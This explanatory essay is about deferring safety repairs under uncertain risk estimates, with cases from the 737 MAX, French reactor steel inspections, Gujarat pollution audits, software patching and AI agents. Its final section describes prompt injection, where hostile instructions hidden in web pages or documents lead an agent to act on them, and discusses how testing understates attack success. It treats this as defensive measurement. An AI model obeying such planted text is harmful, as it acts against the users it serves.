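The analysts presented their estimate to the Corrective Action Review Board of the FAA's aircraft certification office in Seattle. It is unclear how widely the estimate was shared beyond the board. Bahrami said he knew the TARAM process but not the details of this analysis. The FAA did not tell the House committee who else had known of the estimate, and it refused to hand over internal messages about it. On 14 February 2019, Bahrami and other FAA officials briefed the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, and described the Lion Air accident as a "one-off", although the agency's analysts had predicted 15 more like it ten weeks earlier. The public learned of the estimate when the committee released it on 11 December 2019.

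Unlike the NRC at Davis-Besse, which borrowed its guideline from another kind of decision, the FAA had guidelines written for flaws in equipment already in use. One helps officials decide whether a flaw is unsafe enough to need mandatory correction. Another limits the risk that the fleet may accumulate while the manufacturer prepares a repair, and analysts calculate how long the fleet will take to reach that limit. The National Academies found that the board based the urgency of a repair on that time and the expected risk over the next 90 days alone.

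These guidelines mainly set deadlines for repairs. A risk above the first guideline means the manufacturer must fix the flaw, and the FAA had already decided in November that Boeing must do so. A prediction of 15 crashes therefore confirmed that decision but did not require officials to ground the aircraft. They had the legal power to ground it, and the FAA's order on the subject also allowed managers, in rare situations, to depart from the guidelines for reasons unrelated to the risk analysis.

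The FAA seems to have used the estimate as intended. Dickson told CNBC that the analysis was meant to help determine how quickly Boeing should have to fix MCAS, and Boeing says the schedule was fully consistent with the result. It is harder to establish whether the FAA followed its method correctly. The Academies' reviewers had a copy of the MAX analysis, but FAA management declined to discuss it with them, so they did not comment on it.

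### The evidence that stopped the flights

By 12 March, after the second crash, regulators in China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and several other countries had grounded the MAX, but the FAA had not. That evening its acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review of the data "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA later told FlightGlobal that a further TARAM analysis, completed the same day, had supported its decision to ground the fleet.

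By Bahrami's account, physical evidence changed his mind. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed him the flight paths of the two aircraft on one screen, and they matched. Investigators had also found a part from the second aircraft's wing flaps in the retracted position, and MCAS operates only when the flaps are retracted. Bahrami told Elwell that they needed to ground the fleet, and the FAA issued the order at three o'clock that afternoon.

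The foreign regulators had grounded the aircraft without waiting for this evidence. The FAA wanted data before it would stop flights, but it had accepted an untested judgement about pilots as a reason to let flights continue. NRC officials had applied similarly uneven standards of evidence at Davis-Besse.

### A warning left until 2020

Boeing had deferred the repair of a related fault before either crash. The MAX was supposed to have an "AOA Disagree" alert, a cockpit message that appears when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than ten degrees for more than ten seconds. In 2015, while correcting another problem, Boeing's software supplier changed the program so that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Boeing tested and accepted the change without noticing this effect. Fewer than 20% of the MAXs delivered before the Lion Air crash had the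 display.

Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. An internal review concluded that the missing alert did not reduce safety, and in September Boeing decided to leave the repair until a software update planned for 2020. Boeing justified the delay by saying that the alert gave pilots supplementary information and that no emergency procedure began with it. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf agreed to the delay, but nobody independent of Boeing checked the decision.

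Boeing told its supplier about the fault but did not tell the FAA, airlines or pilots. One employee wrote in October 2017 that pilots needed a bulletin about what they might be missing. Boeing prepared a less formal notice for airlines but never sent it. A year after discovering the fault, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working. By the time of the crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work.

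The FAA agrees with Boeing that the alert was not critical to safety. That view is easier to defend for the previous generation of 737s, which had no MCAS. On the MAX, a bad reading from one sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down, so an alert that the sensors disagreed mattered more. Boeing seems to have judged the missing alert in isolation, much as the NRC had judged cracked nozzles and clogged pumps separately.

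The House committee thinks a working alert could have warned the crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft to Jakarta before the fatal flight, and through them the maintenance staff, that a sensor was faulty. Indonesian investigators concluded that the alert's absence left the crew of flight 610 less aware of their situation. The missing alert also weakened Boeing's interim measure, a bulletin sent to pilots on 6 November 2018. The bulletin listed the alert among the signs of a bad sensor, but only for aircraft with the optional display. On more than 80% of the fleet, pilots could not have seen that sign.

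An FAA rule requires every feature of an approved design to work on each aircraft the manufacturer builds, whether or not safety depends on that feature. But the FAA could not enforce this rule against a fault it had not heard about.

### The Academies' review and the FAA's new draft

FAA officials compared a single best estimate of risk with the guideline and sometimes varied one input at a time. The National Academies recommended that they work out the whole plausible range of risk instead. If the range lies entirely on one side of the guideline, the decision is clear. If it falls on both sides, officials should collect more data or give more weight to other protections, such as backups and safety margins. For the MAX, plausible crew failure rates would have produced a very wide range, and MCAS had no second sensor as a backup.

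The review also found no documented process for independent experts to check the estimates or the decisions based on them, and no guidance on when to add up the risks of several flaws in the same aircraft type. It gave the FAA 12 months to study whether independent peer review was workable. FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* notes that the recommendations had deadlines of six to 18 months.

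The FAA has since revised its order on monitoring aircraft in service. In March 2025, almost three years after the review, it published a draft TARAM handbook for comment, which would replace the 2011 version, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from MARPA, a trade association for makers of aircraft parts. The draft has a section on engineering judgement, but no section headings on uncertainty, crew reliability or independent review. The FAA does not appear to have issued a final version by October 2026.

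A draft policy published with it, the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, allows manufacturers to do all or part of the analysis by agreement with the agency. Under this policy, a TARAM result remains one factor among several and does not by itself establish that an aircraft is unsafe. FAA officials would still have to decide whether an estimate like the one from December 2018 was a reason to stop flights.

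## Outside checks that brought action forward: French reactors and factory audits in Gujarat

In October 2016, France's nuclear regulator, ASN, gave the utility EDF three months to inspect steel parts in five of its reactors, without waiting for their refuelling shutdowns. EDF had just sent ASN a file arguing that the reactors were safe to run, and nobody had found a crack in any of the parts. ASN treated the missing information as a reason to shut the reactors down and inspect the parts, whereas the NRC had accepted a delay at Davis-Besse because it had no proof of a leak.

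### Why carbon makes steel easier to break

The parts were channel heads, the rounded steel bases of steam generators. A steam generator is a heat exchanger that cools water from the reactor core. The water reaches about 320 °C, and the channel head helps contain it. The safety case for a French reactor relies on high manufacturing standards to rule out a break in a steam generator, and does not consider what would happen if one broke.

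As a large steel ingot cools, the metal that solidifies first pushes some of its carbon into the metal that is still liquid. The last part to solidify, near the top and centre, therefore ends up with too much carbon. WENRA, an association of European nuclear regulators, calls this macro-segregation. Steelmakers cut off the top of the ingot, but the final carbon content also depends on the shape of the part, according to industry slides published by the NRC. Making a ring removes the centre of the ingot, where the excess is greatest, but a channel head is made from a solid disc, so the carbon-rich steel can stay in it.

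Carbon hardens steel but lowers its toughness, which is its resistance to the growth of a crack. Engineers calculate the load on a crack of depth a as

K = Yσ√(πa),

where σ is the stress pulling the crack open and Y depends on the shapes of the crack and the part. The crack starts to grow when K reaches the toughness of the steel, so the deepest crack that the part can tolerate is proportional to (toughness/σ)². If excess carbon lowers the toughness by 30%, the tolerable depth falls by about half. A stress 40% higher than expected has the same effect.

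Sudden cooling is the main danger. When cold water reaches a hot, thick wall, the inner surface cools first. The metal behind it is still hot and keeps it from shrinking, which pulls open any surface crack. This kind of steel is also less tough when cold.

### From one flawed vessel to 18 reactors

On 7 April 2015, ASN announced that it had found excess carbon in the top and bottom of the reactor vessel at Flamanville 3, which was still under construction. Areva had forged both parts at Le Creusot in 2006 and 2007, according to World Nuclear News' *Five French units to undergo steam generator checks*. ASN then asked EDF to look for the same problem in its operating reactors. It used a flaw in one component as a reason to examine others forged in a similar way, whereas operators tend to cite a sister installation when its record is clean.

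ASN's *Certain EDF reactor steam generators in service could contain an anomaly* (2016) reported that EDF's search had identified suspect channel heads in 18 reactors by June 2016. Engineers had expected the heads to contain at most 0.22% carbon. Six reactors had heads from Le Creusot, with up to about 0.3%. The other 12 had heads from Japan Casting and Forging Corporation (JCFC), and the first inspections of these found about 0.4% in places. WENRA stressed that the carbon problem was separate from the irregular manufacturing records that investigators had also found at Le Creusot.

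In November 2016, Japan's regulator judged it "unlikely" that JCFC's steel parts in Japanese plants exceeded the carbon limits, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The regulator may have been right about those parts, but inspectors in France had already found far more carbon than expected in other parts from JCFC.

### The order of 18 October

EDF sent ASN its technical file on 7 October 2016 and said the file supported the "fully safe operation" of all the affected steam generators. Eleven days later, ASN ordered the inspections to verify that each channel head matched its description in the file. The check was sensible because a calculation for a whole group of reactors is of little use for one whose steel contains more carbon than the calculation assumes.

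EDF had already inspected seven of the 12 reactors with JCFC heads, or was doing so during scheduled shutdowns. It agreed to inspect the other five within three months, and ASN made this legally binding. The table gives EDF's planned dates and the electricity each reactor would have produced at full power in that time.

| Reactor | Planned shutdown | Days | Electricity not produced |
|---|---|---|---|
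| Tricastin 4 | 22 October to 19 December 2016 | 58 | 1.25 TWh |
| Fessenheim 1 | 10 December 2016 to 3 January 2017 | 24 | 0.52 TWh |
| Gravelines 4 | 17 December 2016 to 10 January 2017 | 24 | 0.52 TWh |
| Civaux 1 | 23 December 2016 to 15 January 2017 | 23 | 0.80 TWh |
| Tricastin 2 | 23 December 2016 to 15 January 2017 | 23 | 0.50 TWh |

At an assumed price of €50 per megawatt-hour, the total of 3.6 TWh would have been worth about €180 million. Civaux 1 did not get permission to restart until 24 February, 40 days after the planned date. That delay would add about €70 million if the reactor's shutdown began on time. The resulting €250 million is only a rough guide, because winter prices can be much higher and EDF may have used some of the time for work it would otherwise have done later.

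On 11 January 2017, a week before the deadline, EDF asked for two more weeks to inspect Tricastin 2 because of the risk to the electricity grid, according to ASN's *Carbon concentration anomaly in the steel*. That may have been a sound reason, but EDF had to state it and ask for a specific extension because ASN had set a date. The repair of Chernobyl's control rods had no deadline, so no one had to give a reason for delay or ask for more time.

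### What the technical institute found

ASN relied on IRSN, a separate public institute, for technical advice. IRSN (2016) summarised the institute's review of EDF's file that December. The review covered only the ten 900-megawatt reactors with JCFC heads and left out the two larger ones at Civaux. It examined each quantity in the crack formula.

EDF had found no cracks, either during manufacture or in the reactors. Because an inspection can miss a small crack, EDF assumed that one was present and calculated whether it would grow. IRSN judged that the inspection methods could reliably detect anything larger than this assumed crack.

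IRSN found more to criticise in EDF's treatment of stress. It identified sudden temperature changes that EDF had missed and others it had described poorly. To limit such shocks, EDF had already promised to cool the reactors by no more than 14 °C an hour during shutdown. IRSN accepted this interim measure but recommended others, including steps to reduce the chance of an operator accidentally restarting a coolant pump. It also wanted further justification from EDF for certain cold shocks within six months.

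To assess the steel's toughness, EDF needed to know how much carbon it contained. It measured up to 0.39% on the outside of the heads. The level on the inside, where cold water would strike, mattered most, but EDF had only estimated it, at a maximum of 0.26%, from its theory of how the carbon had spread through the ingot. IRSN and ASN went to JCFC in Japan to find out what had caused the excess, and concluded that EDF's theory was the best explanation and its estimate cautious. IRSN also consulted Bel V, the Belgian nuclear safety body, about the properties of high-carbon steel.

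IRSN concluded that there was "no risk of fracture" in seven of the ten reactors, provided that EDF followed its recommendations and the inspections ordered by ASN found nothing new. "No risk" is too strong for a conclusion with these conditions. EDF had not yet applied its method to the other three reactors, Bugey 4, Fessenheim 1 and Tricastin 4. *Situation of the steam generators* reports that ASN, the regulator, accepted EDF's general case for the 900-megawatt reactors but required tests on full-size replicas to confirm its assumptions. EDF also had to submit a file on each reactor and get ASN's approval before restarting it.

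ASN's *Anomaly in the carbon concentration of the steel* records that all 12 reactors eventually passed. The steel had more carbon than it should have, but it did not prove unsafe.

### Whether the early inspections were worth it

On a simple comparison of costs, the early inspections are hard to justify. Suppose a severe accident would have cost €250 billion. The inspections, at €250 million, would have paid for themselves only if they removed a one in 1,000 chance of one across the five reactors. The inspections could reduce the risk only between the winter and the next refuelling, when EDF could have inspected the heads at little extra cost. Few engineers would have put the risk over those months that high.

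But this comparison requires a credible failure probability, and the plants' safety cases had ruled out a break without estimating its probability. That conclusion depended on the parts meeting their specification, and the carbon measurements had shown that they did not. Until EDF had evidence about the actual steel, any risk estimate would have been close to a guess. The harm from being too strict was also limited, because inspecting a reactor takes weeks and EDF could restart each one as soon as it had justified doing so to ASN.

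The French check worked for three reasons. Measurements showed that the steel did not match its specification. Experts outside EDF found thermal shocks missing from its calculation. And ASN could keep a reactor shut until it was satisfied, so EDF had to produce the evidence. At Davis-Besse, the officials who wanted a shutdown had to produce it. IRSN, the technical reviewer, could not stop a reactor itself, but without its review ASN might have accepted EDF's list of thermal shocks. France merged the two bodies in 2025.

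EDF could not choose its reviewers or replace them if it disliked their findings. One case cannot show how much this mattered. Measuring the effect would require comparing many similar inspections, some by checkers the inspected company chose and others by checkers someone else assigned.

### Factories that bought their own audits

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report such an experiment from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its High Court had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited each factory three times a year, measured pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution board. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

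The rules barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, limited each audit team to 15 factories, and let the board withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. But factories could still look for a lenient auditor, and auditors competed for their business. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At such prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely looked at them.

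The experiment covered all 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of audit. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements at the same factories, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
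- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also visited a sample of factories in the old system near the end of the second year, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. Auditors in the old system reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (air pollution such as soot and dust), while the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were also suspiciously close to the limit. The table gives the share of readings that were between 75% and 100% of the limit.

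| | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chose the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors failed to identify clean factories as well as dirty ones. The colleges found very low readings more often than the auditors had reported them, probably because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than taking a measurement. A regulator therefore could not have corrected the reports by adding a fixed amount to each reading, since many of the numbers had little connection to the factory's actual pollution.

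### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the old system's audits than in the colleges' checks. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some of the original gap may not have been false reporting, because factories knew when the auditors were coming and could have cleaned up for the day, while the colleges arrived unannounced. But factories in both groups could do this, so it does not explain why the gap was smaller under the new system.

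Some firms worked in both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. These firms had the same staff and equipment in both systems, so the difference must have come from their working arrangements rather than from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that factories in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those in the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system, and it fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because the same factories were also far above average on other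 measurements.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, apparently because they were the most likely to face severe penalties from the pollution board. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Accurate reports seem to have changed the behaviour of factories that expected someone to act on them. By contrast, the FAA's alarming estimate for the 737 MAX did not oblige anyone to ground the aircraft.

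The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. Both figures depend on strong assumptions, especially about the harm caused by the pollution. The experiment also lasted only two years, and factories or auditors might eventually have found ways to bribe the colleges.

### What carries over to rare accidents

The experiment supports ending operators' power to choose and pay the people who check their safety estimates, but only as part of a package of four changes. The sample was too small to test the changes separately, and they probably depended on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, an assigned auditor could have kept the higher fee and still made up the readings. Auditors' readings rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own, but this comparison was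 not randomised.

The repeat measurements worked because each one could expose a false report. If an auditor falsified the results at five factories, and each factory had an independent 20% chance of being checked by the colleges, they would have about a 67% chance of checking at least one of the five. With 15 factories, the chance would be about 96%. An error in an estimate that a reactor has a one in 10,000 chance of an accident is much harder to expose, because the reactor will probably run without an accident even if the true chance is ten times as high.

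Paying for accuracy would therefore not work as well for risk estimates. A regulator that paid analysts a bonus for every year their estimates matched events would mostly reward those who said that nothing would happen.

Random assignment and central payment carry over more easily because they do not depend on measuring the final outcome. Repeat measurements can also work if inspectors apply them to the facts behind an estimate. Within days or weeks, inspectors can check the depth of a crack, the carbon content of steel or the time a crew takes to respond to a fault. If inspectors could have made unannounced checks on even a tenth of those facts at Davis-Besse, someone might have asked to see the photographs of the reactor head.

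Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which anyone other than the audited party hired the auditor. The question of who hires the auditor also arises for audits of AI developers. They suggest that complicated industries may need assignments longer than one year, since an auditor has to learn how the client works. A reviewer who spends one week with a reactor's risk model may be independent and still miss important problems.

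Pollution audits also differ from risk estimates in that an auditor who reports a reading without taking it knows the number is false, while engineers who underestimate a risk may sincerely believe their number. Changing who pays the engineers will not give them knowledge they lack. FAA analysts did not work for Boeing, yet they assumed that 99 crews in 100 would cope with a fault in MCAS.

### Several teams, one nuclear system

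In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, tested how much a risk estimate depends on who makes it by giving several teams the same problem and comparing their answers. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four such exercises, on equipment reliability, failures with a common cause, human error and the sequences of events that lead to an accident.

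In the second, described in *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in West Germany. This system supplies water to the steam generators when the main supply fails. The teams had to estimate how likely several parts were to fail together, for example because of a shared manufacturing defect or maintenance mistake.

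A simplified example shows why competent teams can disagree about this. Suppose a plant needs only one of its three identical pumps, and each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million. But if a fraction β of failures has a cause that disables all three pumps, the chance of losing them all is roughly 0.01β, which is much larger than one in a million unless β is tiny.

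| Assumed share of failures that disable all three pumps | Chance that all three pumps fail |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |

Every analyst in this example has the same drawings and the same failure record for a single pump. Their answers differ by a factor of up to 1,000 because of one number, which they can rarely measure well since joint failures are uncommon. This range is illustrative and did not come from Ispra, but estimates for real plants have also differed widely, as FirstEnergy's and the NRC's did for Davis-Besse.

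Human error adds another source of disagreement. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes an exercise with 15 teams from 11 countries, including companies, research institutes and regulators. Among other things, the teams estimated how often routine testing and maintenance would cause a failure, and how often that failure would go unnoticed. A team has to decide which mistakes are possible before it can assign them probabilities. If it leaves one out, its estimate includes no risk from that mistake, just as the NRC's model for Davis-Besse included none from corrosion.

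Comparing teams' estimates can show that some are wrong but not which ones, and teams may agree only because they made the same assumption. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, compare the problem to marking essays. Two examiners can give an essay the same wrong mark, so researchers need some other measure of what the student knows. A simulator can provide such a measure for human error in a control room. The NRC later supported a study that compared analysts' predictions with what reactor crews did in simulated accidents.

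### Which features of a check the evidence supports

The best-supported feature of these checks is direct measurement by someone other than the operator or its chosen auditor. Repeat measurements in Gujarat showed how unreliable the audits were, and carbon measurements in France disproved an assumption on which the safety case depended. EDF took many of the French measurements itself, so independence may matter less when a regulator specifies what to measure and can examine the methods.

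There is also good evidence, from a randomised experiment, for no longer letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. But nobody has shown that this works without repeat measurements, so a regulator that copied only the central fund would be relying on the least tested version of the reform.

Authority to act on the result also matters, although the evidence is less direct. The Gujarat researchers did not vary the penalties at random, so the worst polluters may have cleaned up for other reasons, such as having more low-cost improvements available. The French case is consistent with authority having an effect, but it is a single case. EDF also agreed to the inspections before ASN made them compulsory, but it knew ASN could impose them.

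Of the outside checks, a second calculation on its own has the weakest evidence behind it. It is still useful if the two teams work separately, because a large gap between their answers is a sign that neither is a safe basis for delaying a fix. The next step should be to find which assumption causes the gap and, if possible, measure it. For the three pumps, this would mean searching maintenance records for failures that affected more than one pump, which is cheaper than asking a third team for another estimate.

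## Software patches and AI agents: waiting on estimates of attack

The danger from a software flaw can change from month to month because it depends on whether someone decides to attack, whereas the carbon content of a steel part stays the same. But operators put off thousands of software repairs every year, and researchers can count how many of those flaws attackers later used. Their counts include the deferrals that no attack followed, which accident files leave out.

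### Ratings, forecasts and a list of attacks

Microsoft issues most of its security patches on one day a month. Tenable, a security company, counted 1,130 flaws fixed in these monthly releases in 2025. Operators may need to test a patch and restart their servers to install it, so they often wait. Here the vendor has already fixed the flaw, and the operator chooses to defer installing the patch.

Microsoft rates flaws on an Exploitability Index, which it introduced in 2008. The four ratings are "exploitation detected", "more likely", "less likely" and "unlikely". Microsoft gives no probabilities for them, so an operator cannot put them into the formula for expected loss.

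The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that someone, somewhere, will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It draws on descriptions of the flaw, the time since publication and reports about attacks and attack code. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, a 2023 paper on EPSS, points out that the scores are free, change daily and cover all published flaws, whereas Microsoft's index covers only Microsoft products.

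Neither system measures how much damage an attack would do. For that, the industry uses a severity score called CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) warns that severity and likelihood are fundamentally different. A very severe flaw can still seem unlikely to be attacked. For example, Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists a flaw in PowerScribe, a medical dictation product, with a severity of 9.8 and the rating "Exploitation Less Likely".

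The US cybersecurity agency CISA also publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. An organisation can use the catalogue as a decision threshold by patching every listed flaw within a fixed number of days.

An operator needs the failure probability for its own systems, which is a product of three factors:

chance of harm during the wait = P(someone exploits the flaw) × P(the attack reaches this operator) × P(the attack succeeds there).

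The second and third factors are each conditional on the previous event having happened. EPSS estimates only the first, and only for a wait of 30 days. The operator has to estimate the other two, and is well placed to, since it can check whether the software is reachable from the internet and what other obstacles an attacker would face.

### Why most deferrals do no harm

Attackers exploit only about 5–7% of published flaws, according to *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026). Empirical Security, the company that builds EPSS, reports signs of attacks on about 12,000 flaws each month in *Introducing EPSS v4*, or 5% of the roughly 239,000 with severity scores. This monthly share is close to the share ever exploited, which suggests that attackers mostly keep using the same flaws.

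The share seems to be lower for Microsoft's products. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined 600 Microsoft flaws, of which 13 (2.2%) were in the KEV catalogue. Tenable found that attackers had used 24 (2.1%) of the 1,130 flaws from 2025 before Microsoft released a patch.

Attackers may exploit a flaw without ever using it against a given company. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all exploited flaws never appear in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% appear in more than 10%.

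Suppose a company postpones 1,000 patches by 30 days, and EPSS gives each flaw a 0.1% chance of exploitation. On average, attackers will exploit one of the 1,000 flaws somewhere in the world. If those attacks reach 0.02% of organisations, the company's chance of facing an attack on any of the 1,000 flaws is about one in 5,000.

But the average risk from an exploited flaw can be much higher than the typical risk. If 5% of exploited flaws each reached 10% of firms, the average chance of an exploited flaw reaching the company would be 0.5% from those flaws alone. The risk from the batch would then be about one in 200, or 25 times higher. Almost all of that risk would come from the few flaws that spread widely, so the company gains far more by patching those early than by shortening every wait a little.

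Patching by severity is an inefficient way to find the flaws that attackers will use. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, a company that repairs every flaw with a severity of 7 or more has to work on over half of all published flaws, and attackers will never use most of them. Its staff could spend that time repairing the flaws that matter.

### The record of the forecasts

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) defines two measures that researchers use to judge a ranking of flaws, efficiency and coverage. Efficiency is the share of the flaws a team prioritises that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the team prioritises. If attackers exploit 500 of 10,000 flaws, and a team patches 1,000 flaws, including 400 of those 500, its efficiency is 40% and its coverage is 80%. Published research has found EPSS much better than severity scores by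 these measures.

Empirical Security released version 5 of EPSS in June 2026. On a scale where a random ranking scores about 0.025 and a perfect one scores 1, the new version scored 0.633 and the old one 0.514 on the same data. The company tested its own model, but the scores are public, so others can repeat the comparison. The scale measures how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. An operator deciding how long to wait also needs accurate probabilities, meaning that attackers exploit about one in ten of the flaws scored at 10%. Empirical Security says it improved this accuracy too, but gives no figure.

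NIST, the US standards institute, is more cautious. Its *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that EPSS has "known inaccurate values" and that lists of exploited flaws may be incomplete. The KEV catalogue held 1,226 flaws when *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* examined it, about a tenth of the number that Empirical Security sees under attack in a single month. Part of the gap probably reflects different standards of evidence, but a flaw's absence from the catalogue is still weak evidence that it is safe.

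Of those 1,226 flaws, 275 (22.4%) had no EPSS score before their exploitation became known. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* concludes that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor. This is a little harsh, because EPSS scores only published flaws, and attackers sometimes use a flaw before anyone has published it. But an operator gets no warning from EPSS either way.

Scores can also rise too late. Nucleus' *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* tracked 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA added to its catalogue between October 2025 and March 2026. Their scores moved 121 times more after the listing than before. Nucleus sells software for managing such flaws, and 22 is a small sample. The result is plausible, though, because EPSS uses reports of attacks as an input. A score that rises after an attack is still useful to an operator who has not yet been attacked.

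Microsoft's "less likely" rating is harder to assess. In an undated sample from Risk Based Prioritization's *Microsoft Exploitability Index*, 163 of 195 flaws (84%) had this rating, so it does little to separate one flaw from another. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* argued that Microsoft should have rated all 13 exploited flaws "more likely". But if attackers exploit five of 500 flaws rated "less likely", the rating is reasonable for the group even though it looks wrong for those five. A fair test would compare the share of flaws exploited under each rating.

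Outside experts can disagree about the same rating. In March 2026 Microsoft patched a flaw in its SQL Server database that let a user with few privileges take full control. Details were already public, but Microsoft rated an attack "less likely". Rapid7 (2026) wrote that only "a courageous defender" would defer the patch. An analyst quoted by CyberScoop (2026) said the month's two publicly known flaws, including this one, were "more bark than bite".

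The share of flaws under attack also varies a great deal from month to month. CyberScoop's February 2026 report and its coverage of two later releases give these counts:

| Microsoft release | Flaws patched | Already exploited at release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 59 | 6 (10%) |
| March 2026 | 83 | 0 |
| September 2026 | 974 | 2 (0.2%) |

February's rate would have predicted about 99 exploited flaws in September. The September release was Microsoft's largest ever, and CyberScoop links its size to the use of AI to find flaws. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which tracks such flaws, said he had not seen a matching rise in attacks "yet". The low share of exploited flaws in September may mean only that Microsoft found many flaws before attackers did. If attackers start using AI to turn published flaws into working attacks, the record from earlier years will understate the risk.

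### Ending the wait when an attack becomes possible

An operator can handle this uncertainty by choosing an event, as well as a date, that will end the deferral. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that someone publishes working attack code for a flaw. The operator's risk of a successful attack is negligible before publication and 5% a week afterwards.

If the company waits three months whatever happens, there is about a 6% chance that the code appears during the wait. When it does, the company remains exposed for six and a half weeks on average and has about a 27% chance of being successfully attacked, so the total risk is about 1.6%. If the company instead watches for the code and patches within a week of its appearance, the risk falls to about 0.3%, and the company can still defer the repair for the full three months in 94 cases out of 100.

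Deferring a patch until some event, such as the release of attack code, only works if the company has someone watching, a source that reports the event, and the patch ready to install. Microsoft changes a rating when it decides that the old one was wrong, but not when someone posts attack code that matches what it had already assumed, so the danger can rise while the rating stays the same. Some attacks also begin before the public knows of the flaw. Of the six flaws already exploited when Microsoft released its February patches, only three were publicly known.

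### Measuring attacks on AI agents

The operator of an AI agent often has no patch to install. An agent is a program in which a language model reads material and acts on it, for example by sending an email or changing a file. The model receives both the user's request and this material as text, and it can mistake hostile text in a web page or document for an instruction to follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

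To measure an agent's vulnerability to prompt injection, developers plant hostile instructions in test material, give the agent an ordinary task and count how often it follows them. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and it depends heavily on the test. A developer will get a low rate by reusing attacks that the model saw in training, or by counting only completed thefts when the agent often got halfway. The rate can also differ between a model alone and a product that adds filters and approval screens.

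The risk of a successful attack depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. By the rule of three, a test with no successes in 300 attempts rules out only rates above about 1%, and only for attacks like those in the test.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
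|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | More than 99.9% |

A developer can therefore report that an agent resists 99% of attacks, and an attacker with 100 independent tries would still probably succeed.

Real attempts are not independent, so assuming that they are can make the estimate too high or too low. An average of 1% might mean that one task in 100 is always vulnerable and the other 99 never are. Repeating an attack 100 times on the same task would then succeed for only 1% of tasks. If an attacker keeps repeating the same kind of attempt and the average is 1%, the chance of success in 100 attempts is at most 63%, because any variation between tasks lowers it.

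Attackers who learn from their failures can succeed much more often than those who don't. In an invented example, the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure raises the chance for the next attempt by one percentage point. The chance of at least one success is then 43% after ten attempts and 90% after 20, compared with 10% and 18% if every attempt has an independent 1% chance. A test with a fixed list of attacks can therefore badly understate the risk from a persistent attacker. An attack that finally works may also work on every other company that uses the same agent, much as one shared defect can disable all three pumps in a reactor.

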